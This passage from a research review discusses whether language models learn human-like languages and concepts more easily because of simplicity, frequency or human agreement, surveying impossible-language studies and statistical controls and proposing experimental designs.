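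Bowers and Mitchell also stress that the models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English. They argue that difficulty with other languages only confirms the no-free-lunch theorems, because any learner must do badly on some languages. But the theorems don't determine which languages will be hard. A learner could do badly on English and well on the fixed shuffle, so GPT-2's opposite result is still informative.

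Tim Hunter (2025) states his criticism in his title, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. A constituent is a phrase that behaves as a unit, such as "his very messy bookshelf". In the delayed-marker comparison, for example, the control places the marker immediately after the verb, which is also a rule about position, with a delay of zero. The altered versions add both counting and distance, so the comparison doesn't show which made the marker harder to predict. Placing the marker after the constituent that follows the verb would create distance without requiring the model to count.

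Shuffling can also break up words. In one of Kallini and colleagues' examples, "bookshelf" is split into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf", which a shuffle may scatter across the sentence. Part of the extra difficulty then comes from spelling rather than grammar.

### Tests in other languages

Yang and colleagues extended the study to 12 languages from four families. They trained models on translations of the same sentences, so differences in content would not make one language look harder than another. In 11 languages, the original had lower average perplexity than all its altered versions at every point they checked. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity than the original, but the difference was not significant.

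Comparisons between languages were less clear. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three tokens. A classifier using only perplexity to distinguish real languages from altered ones achieved an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. An increase in perplexity can therefore show that a change made a language harder for the model, but not that the altered language is less natural than every human language.

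Yang and colleagues also changed the order of words within noun phrases, which tests agreement with humans more directly. Some orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun don't seem to occur in any known language. The model had lower perplexity on invented languages that kept phrases together and used one fixed order, even when no human language uses that order, possibly because a fixed order makes the next word easier to predict. But in a separate test of generalization, the model did better on orders found in human languages. The two measures gave different results, so perplexity alone is a poor guide to whether the model shares a human bias.

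Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no general advantage for real languages. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language had lower average perplexity in 28 of the 54 comparisons, almost exactly what chance would produce (*p* = 0.892). It had lower perplexity in eight of nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only two of nine when it reversed the whole sentence or swapped only the first and third tokens.

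Counting wins gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and Ziv and colleagues report that many of the learning curves almost coincided. They also seem to have trained only one model per corpus, since their 81 hours of computing match 81 corpora at about an hour each. Chance differences between training runs could therefore have decided many of the close comparisons.

However, this doesn't explain why Ziv and colleagues' results for the full fixed shuffle differ from those of the other studies. Across that shuffle, partial reversal and delayed markers, their results favoured the real language in only 16 of 27 cases. They split text at spaces and used the same vocabulary size for every language, while the earlier studies used pretrained tokenizers, which divide text into common pieces. Training settings and amounts of data also differed. Ziv and colleagues concede that such choices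 could reverse their results, but argue that a good measure of ease of learning shouldn't be so sensitive to them. This is a reasonable objection to treating small differences in perplexity as evidence of a human-like bias, but it is less convincing against the large effects of shuffling, which Yang and colleagues reproduced in 12 languages.

### Local predictability

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, tested a specific form of simplicity. They measured how uncertain the next symbol is when a learner can see only the few symbols just before it. For a window of *m* symbols, including the next one, the *m*-local entropy is

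H(next symbol | previous m − 1 symbols),

averaged over all the contexts that occur. A language has low local entropy if nearby symbols are good clues to what comes next.

Suppose two languages each encode two coin flips, *x* and *y*, as a string of four symbols. One writes *xxyy* and the other writes *xyxy*. Each language has four equally likely strings, so a learner that sees all the preceding symbols faces 2 bits of uncertainty per string in both. The 2-local entropy is the uncertainty about the next symbol when the learner sees only the previous symbol and doesn't know its position. In *xxyy*, the next symbol matches the previous one five times out of six, so the 2-local entropy is 0.65 bits. In *xyxy*, it matches half the time, so the 2-local entropy is 1 bit. Changing the order from *xxyy* to *xyxy* therefore raises the 2-local entropy without changing the total uncertainty.

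Someya and colleagues applied this idea to about five million tokens of newspaper text. They made 123 altered versions using reversals and fixed shuffles. These changes can all be undone, so every version had the same total entropy as the original. With a window of four, local entropy was 2.92 for English, 2.98 for reversed English, between 3.68 and 4.03 on average for the local shuffles, and 4.60 for the full fixed shuffle. This ranking is close to the order of difficulty Kallini and colleagues had found.

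They then trained LSTMs and transformers on all 124 versions. Local entropy with a window of four explained 92.2% of the variance in the LSTMs' final loss and 91.5% in the transformers'. This result is much stronger than a comparison between "possible" and "impossible" languages, because it predicts how hard each altered version will be to learn. It also explains why reversed English is easy for a network even though nobody speaks it, because reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together.

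However, the high percentages come from a narrow range of languages. Shuffles account for 122 of the 124 versions, so the result provides little evidence about rules that depend on phrases or counting. The researchers also estimated local entropy with an *n*-gram model, which predicts each word from the few before it. An *n*-gram model is a simple language model, so the measure is partly the performance of a learner with a short memory. This measure predicts how well learners with longer memories perform, which is informative, but it is more similar to the effect it predicts than a formula would be to a learning curve.

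The second experiment avoids this problem by calculating local entropy exactly. Someya and colleagues generated 225 random automata, which are machines that produce strings by moving between states with fixed probabilities. They trained networks on the strings and measured how far the networks' predictions were from the true probabilities. This measure excludes the uncertainty that even a perfect learner would face. The networks again did worse on languages with higher local entropy.

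Because no person speaks these random languages and the networks had not learned from any other text, neither human agreement nor frequency in earlier training data can explain the result. Someya and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, since random automata with different local entropies may differ in other ways too, and say they have not found the mechanism. Even so, the result is good evidence that a form of simplicity can produce a naturalness effect on its own.

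Simplicity and human agreement may still be related in real languages. Someya and colleagues cite research suggesting that limits on human memory lead people to keep related words close together. If so, human languages have low local entropy because of how people process them, and networks learn them more easily because they also rely on nearby words. The networks would then share one human bias without being specifically biased toward human languages.

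### The reply to the critics

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who co-wrote the 2024 study, defend a position close to this one. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they reject Bowers and Mitchell's statement that only two impossible languages were harder than English, arguing that every altered version was harder. Both sides have a point, since the original study found the controls easier in every group, but some of the differences were very small.

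Futrell and Mahowald also say they never claimed that learning needs no prior bias. They say that language models have biases that suit the structure of language, including a preference for local information, and that these biases may be useful for many other tasks. A model can therefore provide evidence about language learning even if it can also learn languages that people don't speak. They think the useful question is which biases explain a model's successes and failures, not whether it passes a test for impossible languages.

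They add that people may not pass such a test either. In a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Kallini and colleagues acknowledge that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, and studies in this debate mostly rely on what linguists consider impossible. If people can learn some of these languages easily, a network might match people in which languages they use but not in which they learn easily, or the reverse, so measured agreement with humans can depend on which of the two researchers test.

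This reply is a convincing defence of studying inductive biases in language models. But accepting it means giving up the simplest reading of the original result, that models learn human languages more easily because those languages are human. The evidence for local predictability supports a narrower claim about which statistical properties make a language easy for these networks to learn.

### What each study varied and controlled

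The table compares these experiments with five from earlier sections. "Varied" means the study deliberately compared cases that differ in the property, and "controlled" means it held the property roughly constant or removed it. "Free" means the property could differ, but the study neither measured it nor held it constant. Frequency covers differences in how often the model saw each concept, either during training or in data from before or outside the experiment. Only the experiment with random automata varied simplicity while controlling both other explanations.

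| Study | What it measured | Simplicity | Frequency | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues, general and narrow misalignment | efficiency and stability of each solution | varied | free | free |
| Zhang and colleagues, training schedules | misalignment at similar training loss | free | free | free |
| Li and colleagues, distance and format | evilness of answers after fine-tuning | free | free | controlled in the format test |
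| Kallini and colleagues, altered English | perplexity and surprisal during training | free | controlled | varied |
| Yang and colleagues, 12 languages | perplexity and generalization | free | controlled | varied |
| Ziv and colleagues, nine languages | perplexity during training | free | controlled | varied |
| Someya and colleagues, altered English | final loss | varied | controlled | free |
| Someya and colleagues, random automata | distance from the true probabilities | varied | controlled | controlled |
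| Carcassi and Szymanik, Boolean concepts | average loss during training | varied | controlled | free |
| Deora and colleagues, rules in GPT-4's prompt | which of two fitting rules the answers matched | varied | free | free |
| Tětková and colleagues, convexity | recall after fine-tuning | varied, as convexity | free | controlled, since all classes were human categories |
| Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld, quantifiers | area under the loss curve | varied | controlled | varied, through monotonicity |
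| McCoy and colleagues, shift ciphers | decoding accuracy | controlled | varied | free |

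## How to design a study that separates the three explanations

Most of the experiments in the table above left at least one explanation uncontrolled. A researcher can control for an unwanted explanation by measuring the variable behind it and adjusting for that variable statistically, or by setting the variable's value in the design. Adjustment is easier, but it can leave an apparent naturalness effect where none exists.

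### What a noisy frequency count leaves behind

Suppose a researcher scores many concepts for ease of learning (E), human agreement (A) and training-data frequency (F). Ease correlates 0.7 with frequency, agreement correlates 0.8 with frequency, and ease and agreement correlate 0.56 with each other. The partial correlation between ease and agreement, which removes the part that frequency can account for, is

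r(E, A | F) = (r_EA − r_EF r_AF) / √[(1 − r_EF²)(1 − r_AF²)].

Because 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, the result is zero, and frequency explains the whole link between agreement and ease.

In practice the researcher has only a count of the concept's name or instances, which contains errors. The reliability ρ of the count is the proportion of its variance that reflects the true frequency. Random errors multiply each correlation with frequency by √ρ, so the formula becomes

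r(E, A | count) = (r_EA − ρ r_EF r_AF) / √[(1 − ρ r_EF²)(1 − ρ r_AF²)].

With a reliability of 0.7, the partial correlation is (0.56 − 0.392) / √(0.657 × 0.552) = 0.28. Half of the original correlation remains after the adjustment, although agreement has no effect of its own. With 200 concepts, this correlation would be significant at p < 0.001.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) gives a more familiar example. Hot days increase both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. In 120 simulated days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after adjusting for the recorded temperature. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. Over 10,000 simulations, the correlation after adjusting for the ratings was falsely significant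 92% of the time. Larger samples increase this error rate because they make it easier to detect the part of the confounder that the adjustment missed.

A more reliable measure of a confounder such as frequency always reduces the false correlation if the other predictor's reliability stays the same. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability, but *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern arises from assuming that both predictors are equally unreliable.

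A researcher who knows the reliability ρ can correct for measurement error by dividing each observed correlation with frequency by √ρ. If the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of assumed values. The results for the example above are as follows.

| Assumed reliability of the count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation between ease and agreement | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

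The data could support a positive, zero or negative effect of human agreement, depending on a number that studies of language models rarely report.

In practice, measures often overlap in how they relate to ease of learning. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that language models' loss on passages of text had an average correlation of 0.73 with an index of word frequency and 0.62 with an index of the age at which people learn words. Part of either correlation could be due to the other index.

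The correction also assumes that the errors are random. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) counts the words in a concept's name in a public collection of text, because the training data of the models it tests can't be searched. It warns that such counts confound how common the words are in English with exposure to the concept. A concept named with everyday words will always seem more frequent than it is, and no reliability coefficient corrects for this bias.

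### Crossing the factors

In a crossed design, the researcher chooses concepts so that every combination of the factors occurs. Three factors with two levels each (simple or complex, frequent or rare, human-like or unfamiliar) give eight combinations. If simple concepts are easier than complex ones among both frequent and rare concepts, frequency can't explain the difference. The design can also reveal interactions, such as frequency mattering only for complex concepts.

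Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, crossed two of the three factors, difficulty and frequency. They trained small networks to report four features of a list of 32 binary inputs. Two features were easy (each was the value of a single input) and two were hard (each was the sum of four inputs modulo 2). One easy and one hard feature were present in 50% of examples, and the other two in 10%. The networks reached perfect accuracy on all four, yet the easy features explained more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the hard ones, and common features explained more than rare ones of the same difficulty.

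This is good evidence that simplicity and frequency have separate effects on representation. But a network that always answers no is right 90% of the time for a rare feature, so the design changed how informative the labels were as well as how often the feature occurred. A study can avoid this by keeping half the labels positive and varying how many examples the network sees.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the easy feature dominated only because networks learned it first. Training on the hard feature first reduced the easy feature's dominance but did not remove it. In another experiment, one type of image network learned shape more slowly than colour but represented shape more strongly. We therefore can't reliably infer how easily a network learned a concept from how strongly it represents that concept.

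Human agreement is the hardest factor to vary independently of the others, partly because people differ. In the original 1961 experiment, adults learned type II ("red if and only if large") faster than type IV ("at least two of red, large and circle"), as description length predicts. But *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) describes later work in which adults found type II no easier than types III to V unless the instructions encouraged them to look for rules or attend to particular attributes. Adults who had to sort by brightness, hue and saturation, which are hard to attend to separately, found type II harder than type IV, and studies of children and monkeys suggest the same order.

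Pape and colleagues explain both orders with one measure. They add up the uncertainty about an object's label that remains when a learner knows none, one, two or all three of its attributes. If the learner picks the most informative attributes, the total is 2.0 bits for type II and 2.3 for type IV. Averaged over all choices of attributes, it is 2.7 for type II and still 2.3 for type IV. A network that learns type IV more easily than type II would therefore match one group of people but not another. A study should specify in advance which group it will compare the network with, or better, give people the same task as the network.

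The order of difficulty for a network can also depend on its earlier training. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024), a network first trained on many concepts drawn from a language of logical rules showed the same trend in difficulty across the six types as a model of human rule learning.

### Renaming concepts and controlling the training data

Renaming things is a simple way to reduce the influence of earlier training. If a prompt describes objects as "fep" and "dax" instead of "red" and "blue", a pretrained language model can't use what it knows about the English words. But renaming removes the words' frequency and their human associations together, so it can separate simplicity from the other two explanations but not those two from each other.

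Renaming would have little effect in a model trained from scratch, because all words are meaningless to it at the start. The researcher can control such a model's training corpus directly.

One method is to remove something from natural text before training a model on it. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) calls this controlled rearing, after experiments that restrict what newborn chicks see. It describes a study that trained language models on a corpus without phrases like "a beautiful five days", and on versions with the words of those phrases reordered. The same method could show whether a concept is easy for a model when nobody in its training data has used it.

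Another method is to keep the word counts the same and change how the words combine. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) made two changes to a corpus of simple stories, separately and together. One shuffled the words within each sentence, and the other replaced each content word with a random one of the same grammatical class while keeping overall word frequencies the same. Word frequency therefore can't explain a difference between models trained on the original words and models trained on the replacements.

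Artificial grammars give the most control because the researcher sets every frequency. However, *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) points out that corpora generated from them rarely reproduce how meaning and grammar interact in natural language. It suggests taking the meanings from natural text and expressing them through different invented grammars.

### Injecting an invented taxonomy

Injection is a compromise between natural and artificial data. The researcher continues training a partly trained language model on ordinary text, with invented facts mixed in at a chosen rate. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether models form categories that nobody names.

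They invented eight entities with nonsense names and placed them at the ends of a binary tree with three levels of branching. Every branching point has two properties, which all entities below it share. Siblings therefore share six properties, entities one step further apart share four, and the rest share two. The training text contained sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", which gives one property of one entity, and never mentioned the categories.

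The models were Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of language models with public training data, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For 5,000 training steps, four of the 32 sequences in each batch contained invented facts. These facts made up about 2–4% of the text. Every pairing of an entity with a property at the same level of the tree appeared equally often.

To measure generalization, Sobotka and colleagues gave one entity an extra property P and never mentioned P with its sibling E. Each of the six entities outside that pair got an extra property of its own, C₁ to C₆. The induction advantage is

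average over sentence frames of [log p(P | E) − average of log p(Cᵢ | E)].

A value of 0 means that, under the model, E is no more likely to have its sibling's property than the others' properties. With natural logarithms, a value of 2 means that the model gives P about seven times the probability of a typical Cᵢ.

The models came to favour P, but the preference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. Frequency can't explain this result, because P and the control properties were equally common. The models are also unlikely to have inherited the categories from human text, because the names were invented. The shared properties must have caused the preference. This is closest to the simplicity explanation, since grouping the entities shortens the description of the facts.

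Earlier data can also make a concept harder to learn. In a further experiment, some models first learned a different grouping of the same eight names. They then learned the new grouping less well than models that had started with it, although both sets of models saw the same facts about it equally often. Sobotka and colleagues attribute this to interference. The extra training steps are an unlikely cause, because models with more ordinary pretraining generally showed a larger induction advantage.

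With the same injected data, larger models had a smaller induction advantage. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize individual facts quickly and so have less need to group them. In support of this, the larger Pythia models memorized faster and had a smaller advantage in the first 1,000 steps.

Each model kept the learning rate of its original training run, so size may not have been the only difference. The paper also calls extending P to the sibling "correct", but the training text linked P with one entity in every batch for 5,000 steps and never with the sibling. A model that treats this absence as evidence that the sibling lacks P may be reasoning better than one that extends P. Varying how often P appears would help to separate a failure to generalize from a justified inference that the sibling lacks P.

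The invented facts were also much more concentrated in the training text than a rare fact normally would be. In preliminary tests with sparser injection, the models didn't even memorize the facts. When the researchers returned one model to its original, much larger batches, invented text fell to about 0.1% of the total. The model learned more slowly but still preferred the sibling's property.

### When pretraining should change what is easy

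These experiments show that earlier data can affect which concept a model learns easily, but not when to expect this effect. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematically when it occurs in diagonal linear networks. Such a network predicts with a weighted sum of its input features, and each feature's coefficient is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. Pretraining leaves larger first-layer weights on the features it used. Before fine-tuning, the researcher resets the second layer to a chosen scale.

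Many sets of coefficients can fit the fine-tuning data. Anguita and colleagues prove that training ends at the set with the smallest total penalty, and that the form of the penalty depends on the initial weights. If *aᵢ* is the coefficient of feature *i* after pretraining and *bᵢ* is its coefficient after fine-tuning, three limiting cases are

- Σ bᵢ² / |aᵢ|, which favours features that pretraining used
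- Σ bᵢ², which ignores pretraining and spreads the weight over many features
- Σ |bᵢ|, which ignores pretraining and favours using few features.

For example, suppose the learner from the first section, which sees labels only for large objects, has features that include colour and the product of size and colour, coded as +1 and −1. For large objects the two features are identical, so any coefficients that add up to 1 fit the labels. If pretraining left colour with a coefficient of 4 and the product with 1, the first penalty gives coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2. On small objects the two features have opposite signs, so the prediction is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the colour, and the network follows "red". If pretraining gave the product the larger coefficient, the network follows "red if and only if large". With the second penalty, both coefficients are 0.5 regardless of pretraining, so the two features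 cancel out on small objects.

Pretraining should matter most when the new concept uses features that pretraining also used, when the initial weights and the reset second layer are small, and when the first layer is large relative to the second. If the initial weights or the reset layer are very large, the network behaves as if it had never seen the pretraining data. If a study finds no effect of frequency, its fine-tuning settings may have prevented one.

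The theory also implies that the effect of more pretraining data should level off. Once there are at least as many pretraining examples as features, the network recovers the true coefficients exactly, and further examples change nothing. The strength of each feature's effect on the pretraining labels still matters.

Anguita and colleagues tested the role of the initial weights in an image network that they pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on two others. As predicted, larger initial weights made the network generalize less well after fine-tuning, and a smaller reset layer helped with intermediate amounts of data. But they did not control how many features the old and new classes shared, which is the part of the theory most relevant to naturalness. The theory also takes the features as given, so it can't explain how a network comes to represent the product of size and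 colour.

### A complete experiment with the eight objects

An experiment on "red" and "rarge" (red if and only if large) could separate all three explanations. The researcher would train 30 small transformers per condition from scratch on artificial sentences. Each sentence would describe an object by its size, a second attribute, its shape and ten irrelevant attributes, then state whether the object has some further property. Each attribute would have two values, giving 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 different descriptions, and the researcher would keep a quarter of them for testing. Every object would appear equally often, and every property would apply to half the objects.

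The researcher would vary three things.

- For simplicity, the second attribute in the descriptions is either colour or rarge. The concept with its own attribute has the shorter description.
- For frequency, 10,000 sentences involve properties that follow one concept, and 1,000 involve properties that follow the other.
- For agreement, one concept determines ten different properties and the other determines only one, whatever the number of sentences.

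The last factor replaces real people with invented speakers whose statements depend on one way of grouping the objects. Shared properties define the speakers' categories, as in *Latent Taxonomies*. The design separates the number of properties from the number of sentences, although the number of properties could count as another kind of frequency.

After this training, each network would learn a new property from 200 labelled sentences about large objects only. It would then classify small objects, on which the two concepts always disagree. The main score is the percentage of answers that fit "red" minus the percentage that fit "rarge", so 100 means the network always follows "red" and −100 means it always follows "rarge". The table shows which concept the network would follow under each explanation when the descriptions give colour.

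| More frequent concept | Speakers' concept | Simplicity | Frequency | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | red | red | red |
| red | rarge | red | red | rarge |
| rarge | red | red | rarge | red |
| rarge | rarge | red | rarge | rarge |

The explanations may all be partly right. Suppose the scores in the four rows are 70, 50, 30 and 10. Their average, 40, is the effect of simplicity. The score is 40 points higher when "red" is the more frequent concept than when "rarge" is, so frequency moves the score 20 points above or below the average. Agreement moves it 10 points in either direction. These effects add up because 70 + 10 equals 50 + 30. If the two sums differed, frequency and agreement would interact.

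In four more conditions, the descriptions give rarge instead of colour. Swapping the small red objects with the small blue ones turns "red" into "rarge", so reversing all three factors produces the same task with the names exchanged. The score should change sign but not size, apart from chance variation. If it doesn't, there is probably a mistake in the code.

Before teaching the new property, the researcher would record the linear decodability and online code length of both concepts at a layer chosen in advance. The researcher would also train separate copies of each network on the two concepts, using labels for all eight objects, to measure their full learning curves and sample complexity. The researcher would then check which measures predict the network's choice between the concepts. Repeating the experiment with several scales for the final layer would test whether the influence of earlier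 data depends on fine-tuning settings, as Anguita and colleagues' theory implies.

A second stage would use a language model pretrained on real human text. The model would learn the new property from descriptions in either English or nonsense words. If only simplicity matters, its preference for "red" should be equally strong in both versions. A stronger preference in English would mean that human text contributed, through frequency, agreement or both.

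To tell these explanations apart, the researcher could inject sentences about properties that follow "rarge", varying the number of sentences and whether they concern one property or ten. If frequency explains the preference for "red", more sentences should weaken it. If agreement explains it, ten properties should weaken it more than one, even with the same number of sentences. The researcher would also give people the task, to measure their preference instead of assuming it.

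### Concepts without an agreed definition

The results don't apply directly to concepts such as honesty or harm, which have no exact rule like "red if and only if large". Someone who answers "I've never been convicted" to hide a crime is saying something true in order to mislead. The answer is honest if honesty means saying only what one believes, but dishonest if honesty means not trying to create false beliefs. These definitions differ in length and in which answers qualify as honest, so a study of honesty has to choose one or rely on people's judgments.

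If the study relies on human judgments to label a concept such as honesty, human agreement can't be varied separately, because it determines the labels. The researcher can't compare the human version of honesty with an equally simple version that people don't recognize, because there is no formula to hold constant. Frequency is just as hard to control, because people are honest or dishonest in many conversations that never mention honesty. Removing the word from a corpus would leave most of the relevant examples in place.

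Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomies are small, balanced and free of noise, while real categories overlap, have exceptions and depend on which property is in question. They expect a messier taxonomy to weaken the effect rather than reverse it, but have not tested this. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik similarly note that their models of language are useful because they simplify, but that the explanations still need to be checked under more realistic assumptions.

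Artificial studies can show that simplicity, frequency or agreement can produce a naturalness effect, and roughly how large the effect is in a given network, but not which of the three explains how a language model treats honesty. In a more modest study, researchers could write several exact definitions of honesty, label the same conversations by each definition and compare how easily a model learns them. Conversations that the definitions label differently would show which definition the model's generalizations follow, though people might still dispute whether any of the definitions is right.
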